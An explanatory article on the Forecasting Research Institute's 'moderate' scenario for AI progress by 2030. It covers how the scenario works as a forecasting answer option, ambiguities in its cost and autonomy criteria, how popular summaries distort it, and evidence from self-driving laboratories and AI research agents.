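# What "moderate" AI progress by 2030 means: research labs, novels and delegated projects as forecasting criteria

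## Where the three scenarios come from

The moderate scenario is a description, a little under 300 words long, of what artificial intelligence might be able to do by the end of 2030. In it, AI is an effective collaborator. In the accompanying slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid scenario, it competes with the best humans or surpasses them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make better predictions, published all three in 2025 and has since been asking experts which will turn out closest to the truth.

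The three scenarios are the answer options to a forecasting question, although they read like short pieces of futurism. Most of their peculiarities make sense only when they are read as answer options.

### What makes a prediction checkable

A forecasting question is a question about the future whose answers someone can later mark right or wrong. "AI will be very capable by 2030" is too vague to be marked this way, because a person who expected modest progress and a person who expected a revolution could both look back in 2031 and feel vindicated. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes such ambiguity as a standing problem of earlier AI surveys, since it lets forecasters with quite different views each claim to have been more accurate.

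To repair the claim, its author has to add a deadline, a criterion and a judge. Sometimes this is easy. In 2011 the organisers of a US government forecasting tournament asked whether Joseph Kabila would remain president of the Democratic Republic of the Congo through the end of January 2012, a question that appears in *Compromising improves forecasting*, a later reanalysis of the tournament's data. The deadline is explicit, and the criterion and the judge hardly need stating, since who holds a presidency is normally a matter of public record. No such record exists for what AI can do, so anyone who asks about AI capabilities has to write the criterion as an operational definition, which states what an observer would have to see before counting the claim as true. The question's resolution is the procedure that then gives it a final answer.

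One of FRI's own questions shows how much work this can take. In 2025 it asked for the highest score that any AI model would reach by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031 on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The score was the percentage of problems solved in the three existing tiers of difficulty, excluding a harder fourth tier then in preparation. Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, would judge the result. If Epoch stopped publishing credible results, FRI would ask at least three outside specialists in AI evaluation to advise on the answer. If somebody altered the problems, FRI would try to commission a test on the April 2025 version. If a model had been trained on the problems, FRI could adjust or disqualify its score. These details turn "AI will be very capable at mathematics"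 into a claim that can be proved wrong, something like "a model will solve at least 75% of these problems by 1 January 2031, according to Epoch AI".

Some criteria can't be reduced to a percentage. For example, FRI also asked whether AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Forecasters may later disagree about what counts as "substantially", so FRI left that decision to a panel of five mathematicians who specialise in the field of the solved problem. A majority would have to agree that the AI-assisted part was original and important, and that it probably could not have come about without the AI. This still requires judgement, but FRI has specified in advance who will judge and by what test. Much of the scenarios' text calls for similar judgement.

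Even a carefully drafted question can be ambiguous. In one survey, FRI asked how much of their classroom time American schoolchildren would spend with AI teaching tools. Forecasters read the question in opposite ways, so Murphy and colleagues dropped it from their analysis.

They prefer to resolve questions by "ground truth", meaning a reputable data source or independent research with expert input. Where no data exist, they plan to ask the panel on the resolution date for its best estimate of the true value. For cases in which nobody can observe the truth, they are also exploring methods that score forecasters by comparing their answers with those of other participants. They leave some questions unresolved. For example, they asked whether AI's effect on society by 2040 would rank with that of credit cards, electricity or agriculture, and announced at the outset that they would never resolve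 the question because it is inherently subjective.

The scenario question resolves at the end of 2030. That December, FRI will ask a panel of experts which of the three scenarios, as written, best matches AI progress up to that point. FRI classifies this as ground truth, although it will be the result of a poll.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) was the first to receive the question. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the panel in June 2025. It is "longitudinal" because the same people answer repeatedly, which shows how their views change. FRI's chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on expert prediction. The institute also studies bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to *About FRI*.

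FRI tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI also put the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, most of whom had proved unusually diligent in earlier research.

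Each survey has five or six questions, and participants give both numbers and written reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year of participation. It also awards prizes for accuracy, which it can do only because most of the questions have a resolution. It plans to run the surveys for at least three years and repeat some questions annually. The surveys are slightly less frequent than their usual description, "monthly", suggests. FRI reports in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) that the ninth closed on 10 June 2026, about a year after the launch.

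The people who agree to fill in FRI's monthly surveys about AI are not a random sample of those it invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of invitees, had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, in which worries about AI risk are common. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. The researchers weighted the responses to correct for both differences, and their headline results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting can correct only for recorded traits, and how strongly a person already feels about AI probably wasn't recorded.

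The superforecasters, by contrast, are included for their forecasting record and need not know much about AI. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university groups to compete at predicting hundreds of geopolitical events. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a paper by members of one of the groups, explains that IARPA ranked them by the Brier score. The score is based on the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 80% gets (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

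The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

and this is smallest exactly when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected result worse.

FRI calls someone a superforecaster if they finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of that tournament, or later earned the title through very accurate predictions on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Most of LEAP's superforecasters qualified through the tournament. Follow-up research found that they stayed accurate over several years, which luck alone would not explain.

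It is less clear how far that record carries over to forecasts about AI in 2030. The tournament's questions were about politics, economics and war, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, a paper with data from another competing team, reports that they typically resolved within 12 months. The scenario question is about a technology with few close precedents, more than five years ahead. Murphy and colleagues do not assume that forecasters who are accurate over short periods are also accurate over long ones, and one purpose of the panel is to test this.

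The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) included the scenario question in LEAP's first survey, under the title "General AI Progress", alongside questions on FrontierMath, driverless taxis and employment. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) dates that survey to the summer of 2025. Forecasters were therefore looking at the AI systems of mid-2025 when they first judged how far away the moderate scenario was.

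### Why economists needed the scenarios

A few months later, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), several of whom had also worked on LEAP, gave the same three texts to a second group of people. Their paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, studies what AI would do to the American economy, and this use has made the texts much better known. The survey, called the economic effects study below, ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

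The difficulty was that a forecast of AI's economic effects depends both on how capable AI becomes and on what an economy does with AI of that capability. For example, two economists could both expect the economy to grow by 2.5% a year but disagree about how capable AI will become.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist A: probability of the scenario | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
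| Economist A: growth if it comes true | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Economist B: probability of the scenario | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
| Economist B: growth if it comes true | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The overall figure in the last column is the average of the growth rates, weighted by the probability of each scenario. A doubts that AI will get very far but thinks it would transform the economy if it did. B expects AI to progress much further but to have much less effect on growth. Their overall figures are the same, so a survey that asked only for that figure would miss both disagreements.

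Karger and colleagues therefore asked for the other columns too. Respondents gave a probability for each scenario, then an overall forecast of growth, employment, inequality and other variables, and then conditional forecasts, which are forecasts of the same variables assuming that a given scenario had come true. Real answers do not add up as neatly as those in the table, because the researchers asked for medians rather than averages. But they checked whether each person's conditional and overall forecasts could fit together, and went back to those whose forecasts could not.

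The separation let them test Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. In their analysis of long-run forecasts, the disagreement appeared to be mainly about what highly capable AI would do to an economy.

For this to work, the scenarios must describe only what AI can do. If the moderate scenario had included most companies using AI agents for their projects, it would have given people forecasting growth part of the answer, since economists dispute how quickly businesses adopt a technology. Karger and colleagues therefore told respondents that the scenarios concern AI's capabilities, and that regulation, social norms or difficulty integrating new systems could delay its use.

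The final sample was 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The expert group was much smaller than LEAP's, but each expert did much more work. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted, 147 (about 3%) finished the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion. The economists who finished were younger, less experienced and more often European than those on the invitation list, but weighting for experience and continent made little difference to the main results. The researchers did not weight the other groups, and they advise reading those figures as the views of the participants, not of AI experts or superforecasters in general.

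FRI still uses the scenarios in LEAP. In spring 2026 it asked panelists when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive, and in the next survey it asked them to estimate the risk of major harm from AI under particular scenarios of AI progress. The scenario descriptions are a few hundred words written in 2025, and any vagueness in them makes every conditional forecast that relies on them vague too.

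Most people who have heard of the moderate scenario know it from a summary. The summary in the Forecasting Research Institute's post (2026) announcing the economic effects study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes a world in which AI can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, produce high-quality novels, manage complex business roles and complete coding tasks that would take a human five days. Robots can find their way around homes and perform basic tasks there. The text given to forecasters is longer and more exact, specifying, for instance, how long the novel has to be and how much editing it may need.

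## What the moderate scenario says

The moderate scenario opens with a sentence that presents AI as an effective collaborator in creative, corporate and technical work. The rest consists of about ten claims about what AI systems can do by the end of 2030. Karger and colleagues group the content of all three scenarios under five indicators: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. "Agency" means roughly the ability to carry out a series of actions towards a goal, rather than just answer a question. FRI did not label the scenario's sentences by indicator, but most are easy to assign to one.

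### The ten claims

The moderate scenario's only claim about research concerns laboratories. In the full text, which Murphy and colleagues reproduce, research and development teams can "lean on" autonomous lab systems with human research assistants. On the most natural reading, the people assist the machines. This arrangement lets the teams make rapid advances in the chemistry of solar cells or the components of fusion reactors. The claim is limited to inventions that are "improvements rather than revolutions". A system that discovered a revolutionary material for storing energy would exceed the moderate scenario, because that discovery is one of the rapid scenario's examples.

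Two of the scenario's claims concern problem-solving. The first is that AI can tackle almost all freelance programming jobs that would take experienced people five days or less, which presumably means five working days, or about 40 hours. "Almost all" is as demanding as the five days, since a system that failed on a quarter of these jobs would fall short even if it could do much longer ones. The slow scenario measures programming jobs by how long they would have taken in 2025, but the moderate scenario doesn't specify a year. If programmers in 2030 use AI to do a week's work in a day, a five-day job in 2030 will be much bigger than one in 2025. FRI almost certainly meant jobs that would have taken five days in 2025.

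The other problem-solving claim is that a company that wants to replace nearly all of its customer service staff with AI "can probably get away with it". The claim excludes customers who object to AI on principle. Without this exclusion, it would be partly a forecast of public attitudes.

Under creativity, AI can draft a 100,000-word novel that a mainstream publisher of 2025 could release after typical human editing. It can also produce a five-minute song that listeners who don't know its origin would judge to have breakout potential and exceptional emotional depth, and would rank with the best songs from the record labels of 2025. This standard is much higher than the one for novels, which only requires a book about as good as an ordinary published novel.

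The first agency claim is that an AI agent can plan a good week-long holiday and change the bookings at the last minute because of bad weather, a delay or a traveller's request. In the scenario, people still run companies, but executives can delegate "multiday operational projects" to software that reliably handles suppliers, budgets and unexpected problems. FRI doesn't say how many days "multiday" means, so a two-day project might qualify.

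The remaining three claims are about robotics. The first is that Level 5 robo-taxis exist. Level 5 is the top level of the standard scale of driving automation. Under the definition FRI quoted for forecasters, a Level 5 vehicle can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any road conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. It may stop for a flooded road or a white-out snowstorm, but it may not be designed to operate only in certain districts, hours or weather. Level 4 vehicles also drive themselves without human intervention, but only in limited conditions or places. In May 2025 Waymo was the only company offering rides at Level 4 or above in the United States, and its service was at Level 4. Expanding that Level 4 service to hundreds of cities would not satisfy the claim.

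Household robots can find their way around any American home, make a cup of coffee, and unload and load a dishwasher, all without guidance and as quickly and reliably as most people. Factory robots can switch between tasks without extensive reprogramming or new equipment. They also make decisions in real time and move around more freely than before.

### Compared with the slow and rapid scenarios

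| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | AI reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems; human-run labs make almost all breakthroughs | Autonomous lab systems with human research assistants make rapid advances, but no revolutions | Autonomous researchers do years of work in months, weeks or days and create game-changing technologies |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take 8 hours | Almost all of those that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
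| Customer service | AI helps a human team and resolves most complaints | AI can replace nearly the whole team | No human can outperform AI |
| Novels | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy human rewriting | 100,000 words, publishable after typical editing | Pulitzer or Booker Prize calibre; the same agent adapts the book into a film and negotiates the contracts |
| Music | A 3-minute song equal to a major-label release | A 5-minute song equal to the labels' best | An album equal to a Grammy Album of the Year |
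| Travel | Plans and books a week's family holiday | Also changes the bookings at the last minute | No separate claim |
| Delegated work | Well-defined tasks of up to an hour, at the level of a competent assistant | Multiday operational projects | Day-to-day execution in general; agents manage a publisher and a film studio like highly competent chief executives |
| Robo-taxis | Better than before, but none at Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 5, 99.9% safer than human drivers, and able to go off-road |
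| Household robots | Coffee and dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | The same chores in any US home, at human speed and without help | Hot drinks, dishes and minor plumbing in any home in the world, faster than most people |
| Factory robots | Specific, repetitive precision tasks | Different tasks without extensive reprogramming | The full range of tasks, including those that need the most dexterity |

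The three levels are not evenly spaced, and each row uses a different scale, so there is no common unit for saying that AI has come, for example, 60% of the way from slow to moderate. The software row goes from half of the one-day jobs to almost all of the five-day jobs, then replaces the time limit with competition against human freelancers. The levels in the household row differ mostly in geography. In the robo-taxi row, "99.9% safer" presumably means a thousandth as many accidents, though FRI doesn't name the measure.

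The slow scenario also describes what AI can't do. In it, no car has reached Level 5, and AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems. AI could therefore exceed the slow scenario in one row but fall short of the moderate scenario in another. FRI expected such uneven progress, so it asks judges which scenario matches best overall.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. As one piece of evidence, Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site he considers optimistic about AI, did not expect robots roughly like the scenario's household robot until mid-2032. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied in the comments that others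 had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

Both complaints are easier to understand if the two sides had different rows in mind. In 2025 it was reasonable to feel that the slow scenario had arrived for literature reviews and emails, but not for a robot at the dishwasher. There was also some confusion about what counts as a capability "arriving".

### What counts as having a capability

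FRI counts a capability as achieved if at least one AI system can do the task at acceptable cost and reliability. The system that does laboratory work need not be the one that writes novels, and neither has to be in use. The claim about novels could still be true if every publisher refused machine-written manuscripts, as long as the manuscripts were good enough to publish. In a reply to another commenter on Bouchard's post, Murphy called this distinction between capability and adoption "absolutely central".

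Defining the scenario by what AI can do, rather than how it is used, makes the claims harder to check, because a capability that nobody uses leaves little evidence. FRI's text departs from this rule in one place, where it says that people still run boardrooms. That is a fact about companies, and it could remain true because shareholders or the law insist on it, even if AI would do the job well. To fit the rule, the sentence has to mean something like "AI is not yet capable of running a company".

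The standard for reliability depends on the context, but typically the system has to be at least as reliable as the people who did the same task professionally in 2025. This is fairly clear for customer service, since a company can compare how many complaints the system and human workers resolve. It is less clear for novels, because FRI does not specify what failure rate to compare with. A program that produced one publishable manuscript in every thousand attempts would not be reliable in any ordinary sense, but professional novelists abandon drafts too. The standard for the dishwasher claim is "most humans", which is probably easier to meet than a professional one.

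The comparison is fixed at 2025. Even if human professionals become much better by 2030, perhaps because they have AI to help them, the AI only has to match what they could do in 2025.

The scenario's cost limit applies to "computational cost", the bill for running the AI, which must not exceed an appropriate professional's salary. Taken literally, this leaves out the price of the household robot, the laboratory's equipment and the wages of the human research assistants. A robot that cost $2 million to build could pass if its computing was cheap. Karger and colleagues paraphrase the condition as doing the task "as inexpensively and as reliably as humans today". This version is simpler and arguably more sensible, but it is a different rule, because a household comparing a robot with a cleaner would count the $2 million.

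### Ten hours' pay or a year's?

The cost rule's second problem is an ambiguity that can change the answer by a factor of hundreds. FRI compares the AI's computing bill with the salary of a professional "using the same amount of time to attempt the task", which could mean the time the AI takes or the time the professional would normally need. These are the same for an AI that works at human speed, but much of the point of using AI is that it works faster.

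Suppose an AI drafts a novel in ten hours that would take a professional writer a year. The figures below are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, including a working year of 2,000 hours. The right-hand column applies the same calculation to a five-day programming job.

| | Novel | Software job |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's pay per hour | $30 | $60 |
| Time the professional needs | 2,000 hours | 40 hours |
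| Time the AI needs | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Budget if the AI's time counts | $300 | $120 |
| Budget if the professional's time counts | $60,000 | $2,400 |

If the professional earns *w* an hour and needs *h* hours, and the AI needs *a* hours, the budget is either *wa* or *wh*. The second is *h*/*a* times the first, which is how many times faster the AI works, so the choice between them matters more when the AI is faster. The ratio is 200 for the novel and 20 for the software.

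Suppose the computing for the novel costs $2,000. If the AI's time counts, the system is far over its $300 budget, so the capability doesn't exist. If the professional's time counts, the system passes easily because it costs a thirtieth as much as the professional.

Counting the AI's time perversely lets a system pass by running more slowly. If the developer slowed the same system down so that it took 100 hours to produce the same novel, still at a total cost of $2,000, its budget would rise to $3,000 and it would pass. This version of the rule effectively limits the AI's hourly running cost to a professional's hourly pay. It can also be too generous. An AI that needed 60 hours for the 40-hour software job would be allowed $3,600, although a human would do the job for $2,400.

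The budget also depends on how the AI's time is counted when a team of AI agents works in parallel. If 100 copies of a system work on the novel together for ten hours, they use ten hours of clock time but 1,000 hours of machine time. At $30 an hour, the budget is $300 by the first count and $30,000 by the second.

FRI probably meant the professional's time, although the wording slightly favours the AI's. It describes a professional who spends "the same amount of time" on an attempt, presumably the same as the AI. But a writer given ten hours would not produce a novel, so counting the AI's time would mean comparing a finished book with a few pages. Counting the professional's time compares the cost of two finished pieces of work, which is what a publisher would want to know. It is also closer to the paraphrase by Karger and colleagues.

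This choice won't matter for many tasks. If the computing for a novel costs $20, the system passes either way. It matters when a system gets good results by brute force, such as by writing dozens of drafts and discarding most of them, or by running for days on a single project. Unless FRI tells judges which hours to count, two of them might agree about everything such a system can do and still disagree about whether it has the capability.

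### What the summaries change

The words "semi-autonomous", "high-quality" and "oversight", which appear in popular descriptions of the moderate scenario, are not in its text.

The phrase "semi-autonomous research laboratories" comes from the post that Karger and colleagues wrote for the institute. It is reasonable shorthand for autonomous systems with human assistants. But in the post, AI can *run* the laboratories, while in the scenario, research teams rely on the lab systems and it is unclear who is in charge. The post also omits the scenario's limit on the inventions. A reader of the post could easily imagine a laboratory making revolutionary discoveries under light supervision, which is much closer to the rapid scenario.

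The post's phrase "high-quality novels" could mislead in the same direction. The moderate scenario requires a draft that an ordinary publisher could bring out after ordinary editing, and many published novels are not high-quality by a critic's standards. Literary distinction belongs to the rapid scenario, which includes prize-winning books. Someone who read "high-quality" as a claim about literary merit, as many people would, might therefore reject a machine-written thriller that met the moderate standard.

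The descriptions of delegated projects vary the most. Wilkins's article for the news site Futurism, *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, describes systems that can "complete complex projects with oversight". Oversight is a reasonable inference, because people still run the boardrooms and do the delegating, but it could mean a manager who approves every payment or one who reads a report on Friday. The scenario's wording suggests the lighter oversight, since the software "reliably" deals with suppliers and budgets, and an executive who had to check each step would not have delegated very much. In the institute's post, the same claim becomes the ability to "manage complex business roles", which is a bigger achievement because a project ends after some days and a role continues indefinitely.

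InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) covers the same survey as Wilkins but gives nearly the opposite impression. It describes the moderate and rapid scenarios together as a future in which AI begins "autonomously performing tasks" that now take skilled people days, and it leaves out the supervision.

Summaries also differ in what they leave out. In the introduction to their paper, Karger and colleagues reduce the moderate scenario to laboratories, five-day software jobs, robots that do the dishes and robo-taxis that can drive anywhere. This version omits two of the three best-known criteria, the novel and the delegated projects. It also omits the human research assistants, which makes the laboratories sound fully autonomous.

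The institute's post, by contrast, includes novels and business roles but not robo-taxis. It also weakens "almost all" five-day software jobs to being able to complete coding tasks of that length, which a system might do only some of the time. Under the post's description, the moderate scenario could come true with no Level 5 vehicles and a fairly unreliable AI programmer. Under the description in the paper's introduction, it could come true even if AI can't write a novel.

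The executive summary by Murphy and colleagues also understates the slow scenario, describing it as progress that will "plateau at close-to-current levels", with few improvements on the AI of 2025. The scenario's text includes robots that can make coffee and empty a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Forecasters who thought of the scenario as a plateau would probably have given it a lower probability than those who went by the text. Because the probabilities for the three scenarios had to add up to 100%, some of the difference would have gone to the moderate scenario.

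## When does an AI system run a research laboratory?

A judge checking the moderate scenario's claim about autonomous laboratories with human assistants has to decide how much of the work the system must do by itself and how good its results must be. FRI doesn't specify either. Engineers who build automated laboratories have argued about both questions for years, and judges are likely to disagree on the same points.

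### What the human assistants leave to the machine

Running a laboratory means choosing a question, designing an experiment, operating the equipment, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. A machine can do one of these jobs without the others. For example, a robot that moves liquids between test tubes operates equipment, but a person tells it which liquids to move. Epoch AI divides the research workflow of a leading AI company into over sixty tasks, but the five jobs above are enough to show what the scenario requires.

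In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) traces the idea to two machines he helped to build. Adam studied the genes of yeast. It stored competing hypotheses in logical form, picked experiments that would tell them apart, ran the experiments with robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. Eve looked for new drugs by testing chemical compounds and using each round of results to choose which to test next.

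Research assistants usually prepare samples, run instruments and carry out analyses that somebody else has planned. If people have this role in the scenario, the AI must design the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next, though people may still do the physical work. The R&D team presumably sets the overall goal. It might ask for a longer-lasting solar cell and leave the AI to work out which compounds to try and why the last batch failed.

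### Which level of autonomy?

FRI used a published scale for the scenario's robo-taxis, which have to reach Level 5, but not for its laboratories, although scales for laboratories exist. For example, the 2020 paper *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* compares the investigator to the driver of a car and adapts the car industry's levels to the laboratory.

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes a five-level scale. At Level 1 machines help with set tasks, and at Level 2 they take over some intellectual work, such as writing a protocol. A Level 3 laboratory completes whole cycles of experiments and needs people only when something unusual happens. At Level 4 the system, which Tobias and Wahab compare to a skilled lab assistant, also revises its hypotheses as results come in. At Level 5 the system is in charge. King's scale runs from 0 to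 5 and defines the same-numbered levels differently.

| Level | What people do, according to Tobias and Wahab | What people do, according to King |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Step in when something unusual happens | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4 | Supply the initial hypotheses, goals and plans | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5 | Set high-level goals; maintain and restock the machines | Nothing in the process of discovery |

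The scenario's division of labour is closest to Level 5 on Tobias and Wahab's scale and Level 4 on King's, which are nearly the same. In both, people set a broad goal and the system runs the research. King's Level 5 also requires the system to identify which scientific problems are important, but the moderate scenario does not.

If Level 3 or Level 4 were enough, existing machines would have met the scenario's requirement for autonomy long before FRI wrote it, which is a reason to prefer this reading to a weaker one. Tobias and Wahab rate a robot arm from 1988, which adjusted a chemical reaction to increase its yield, as Level 3. They put Adam and Eve, both more than a decade old, at Level 4. As of July 2025, they knew of no laboratory at Level 5. However, Karger and colleagues used the phrase "semi-autonomous research laboratories" in their summary, which suggests one of the lower levels.

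Judges should ignore these scales' requirement that machines do the physical work. Tobias and Wahab also describe a version that rates software and hardware separately, and on it a laboratory can reach Level 5 only if machines perform the whole experiment and people do nothing except restock, reset and maintain them. A laboratory where an AI planned an excellent research programme and directed human assistants to carry it out could therefore never reach Level 5, but it would fit the moderate scenario, which includes human assistants. Tobias and Wahab think the software matters more, because laboratory robots almost never do anything that a human worker couldn't.

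### A-Lab's new materials

The levels are also defined loosely enough for experts to disagree about which one fits a single laboratory. A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. People give it a target compound, and its software proposes up to five recipes based on the scientific literature. Robots mix and heat the ingredients and X-ray the product. If the recipes fail, the software uses the results to devise better ones.

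Tobias and Wahab rate A-Lab at Level 4, as does *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026). But *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) uses it as the example of Level 5, in which a laboratory runs its scientific loop without human supervision. By King's definitions it would probably be Level 3, because people chose the targets and the robots could perform only a fixed range of operations. If a panel asked only whether A-Lab was "autonomous", a competent engineer could give any of these answers.

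The bigger dispute was about A-Lab's results. In November 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as novel, in 17 days of continuous operation. Tobias and Wahab give its success rate as 71–74%, or 41 to 43 of the 58 compounds.

In 2024 a group that included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave examined 43 of the claimed products and concluded, in the journal *PRX Energy*, that none was a new material. Their main objection concerned disorder, which occurs when two elements share positions in a crystal more or less at random. A-Lab was trying to make compounds in which each element had its own position, but real crystals are often disordered, and the result may be a mixture that chemists have known for decades. The ordered and disordered versions can produce similar X-ray patterns. The critics thought that about two-thirds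 of A-Lab's successes were probably known, disordered versions of the intended compounds. They also argued that software could not yet be trusted to analyse such patterns without a human expert.

A-Lab's robots worked day and night, and they did make powders. If the critics are right, the system failed at interpreting the results, which is one of the jobs that the moderate scenario gives to the machine. A-Lab illustrates why King recommends reporting a system's autonomy separately from its reliability and from the importance of its discoveries. It also shows the risk of judging a result too soon after publication. If the *Nature* paper had come out in November 2030, panelists voting in December would probably have counted 41 new materials, because the detailed criticism took months to appear.

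### Laboratories directed by language models

A-Lab used specialised software, but more recent laboratories use general-purpose language models to choose the experiments. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on one that made proteins outside living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. The final recipe cut the cost of making protein by about 40% compared with the best earlier method, which is clearly an improvement rather than a revolution. People had chosen the process and the quantity to optimise, so the laboratory was closer to Level 3 than Level 4 on King's scale.

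*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent with even less freedom. It worked with an instrument that separates a chemical mixture and weighs the molecules in it, to find which oxidant, and how much of it, worked best in a reaction. The agent chose the order of the measurements, read the results, detected when a sample had failed to transfer and identified the best oxidant and amount. A separate analysis of the data gave the same ranking. But a researcher had to approve the plan before anything ran, and the agent could not change the approved limits or control the instrument directly.

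The researchers also replayed the stored data while allowing the agent only a small number of measurements. When that number was large enough, the agent found the best conditions sooner, on average, than measuring the samples in random order. This is a weak test, because a competent chemist would also beat random order.

The restrictions were deliberate. The paper argues that researchers should define where an agent may act instead of giving it unrestricted control of hardware. This makes judging harder, because FRI asks what AI is capable of, and a cautious laboratory will not let its AI do everything it can. King makes the same point about highly capable systems that people supervise closely for safety or legal reasons.

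According to *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), self-driving laboratories still depend on a controlled set of options and are not yet good at recovering from faults. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that producing a plan is not enough, and that a system has to demonstrate its autonomy by acting, responding to results and recovering from problems within its constraints. In the moderate scenario, human assistants could handle the recovery, at least for faults like a blocked tube. If they also had to work out that a strange result came from a contaminated sample, they would be doing part of the system's job.

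### How fast is "rapid", and how large is an improvement?

FRI gives no baseline for the "rapid advances" expected from the laboratories. The natural baseline is what a good human team could have done in 2025, since FRI uses that year's professionals elsewhere in the definition. The rapid scenario sets a rough upper limit, because its autonomous researchers reduce years of work to months, weeks or days. Cutting three years to three months, for example, is a twelvefold speed-up. An AI that made an R&D team two or three times as fast would therefore fall in the moderate range, although a strict judge might not call that rapid.

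The number of experiments a laboratory runs is a poor measure of its progress. Tobias and Wahab describe a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found better catalysts for making hydrogen from water. But a laboratory could run as many experiments in the same time and learn very little if it searched in the wrong place. Faster software also can't speed up some experiments, such as testing whether a solar cell survives years of sunlight.

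"Improvements rather than revolutions" is harder to apply, because a discovery's importance often becomes clear only much later. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how scientists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeated sequence in the DNA of certain bacteria. CRISPR is now the basis of gene-editing medicines. A panel voting within a year of that first observation would have called it a curiosity rather than a revolution.

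A judge also has to decide how to classify a system that exceeds the limit. The limit makes more sense as a description of typical results than as a maximum, since one better result wouldn't show that an AI lacks the moderate capability. A system that produced fifty useful improvements and one revolutionary battery would still have that capability, and the battery would also be evidence for the rapid scenario.

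### Research without the equipment

When a self-driving laboratory fails, it can be hard to tell whether the robots or the reasoning caused the failure. Research on AI needs only computers, so it is a cleaner test of the intellectual jobs. Two evaluations from 2026 used it this way.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had finished but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its previous ones. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing for experiments and web access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents'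 papers as they would grade submissions to a leading conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering except for one software bug that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

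The agents' scientific judgement was much worse. They began with hypotheses similar to the human authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests and wrote papers about negative results. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, the agents added caveats and kept the approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, which suggests that a lack of money was not the problem. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

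Of the five jobs, the agents were good at operating the equipment and bad at interpreting results and deciding what to do next. The moderate scenario requires nearly the opposite skills, since human assistants operate the equipment.

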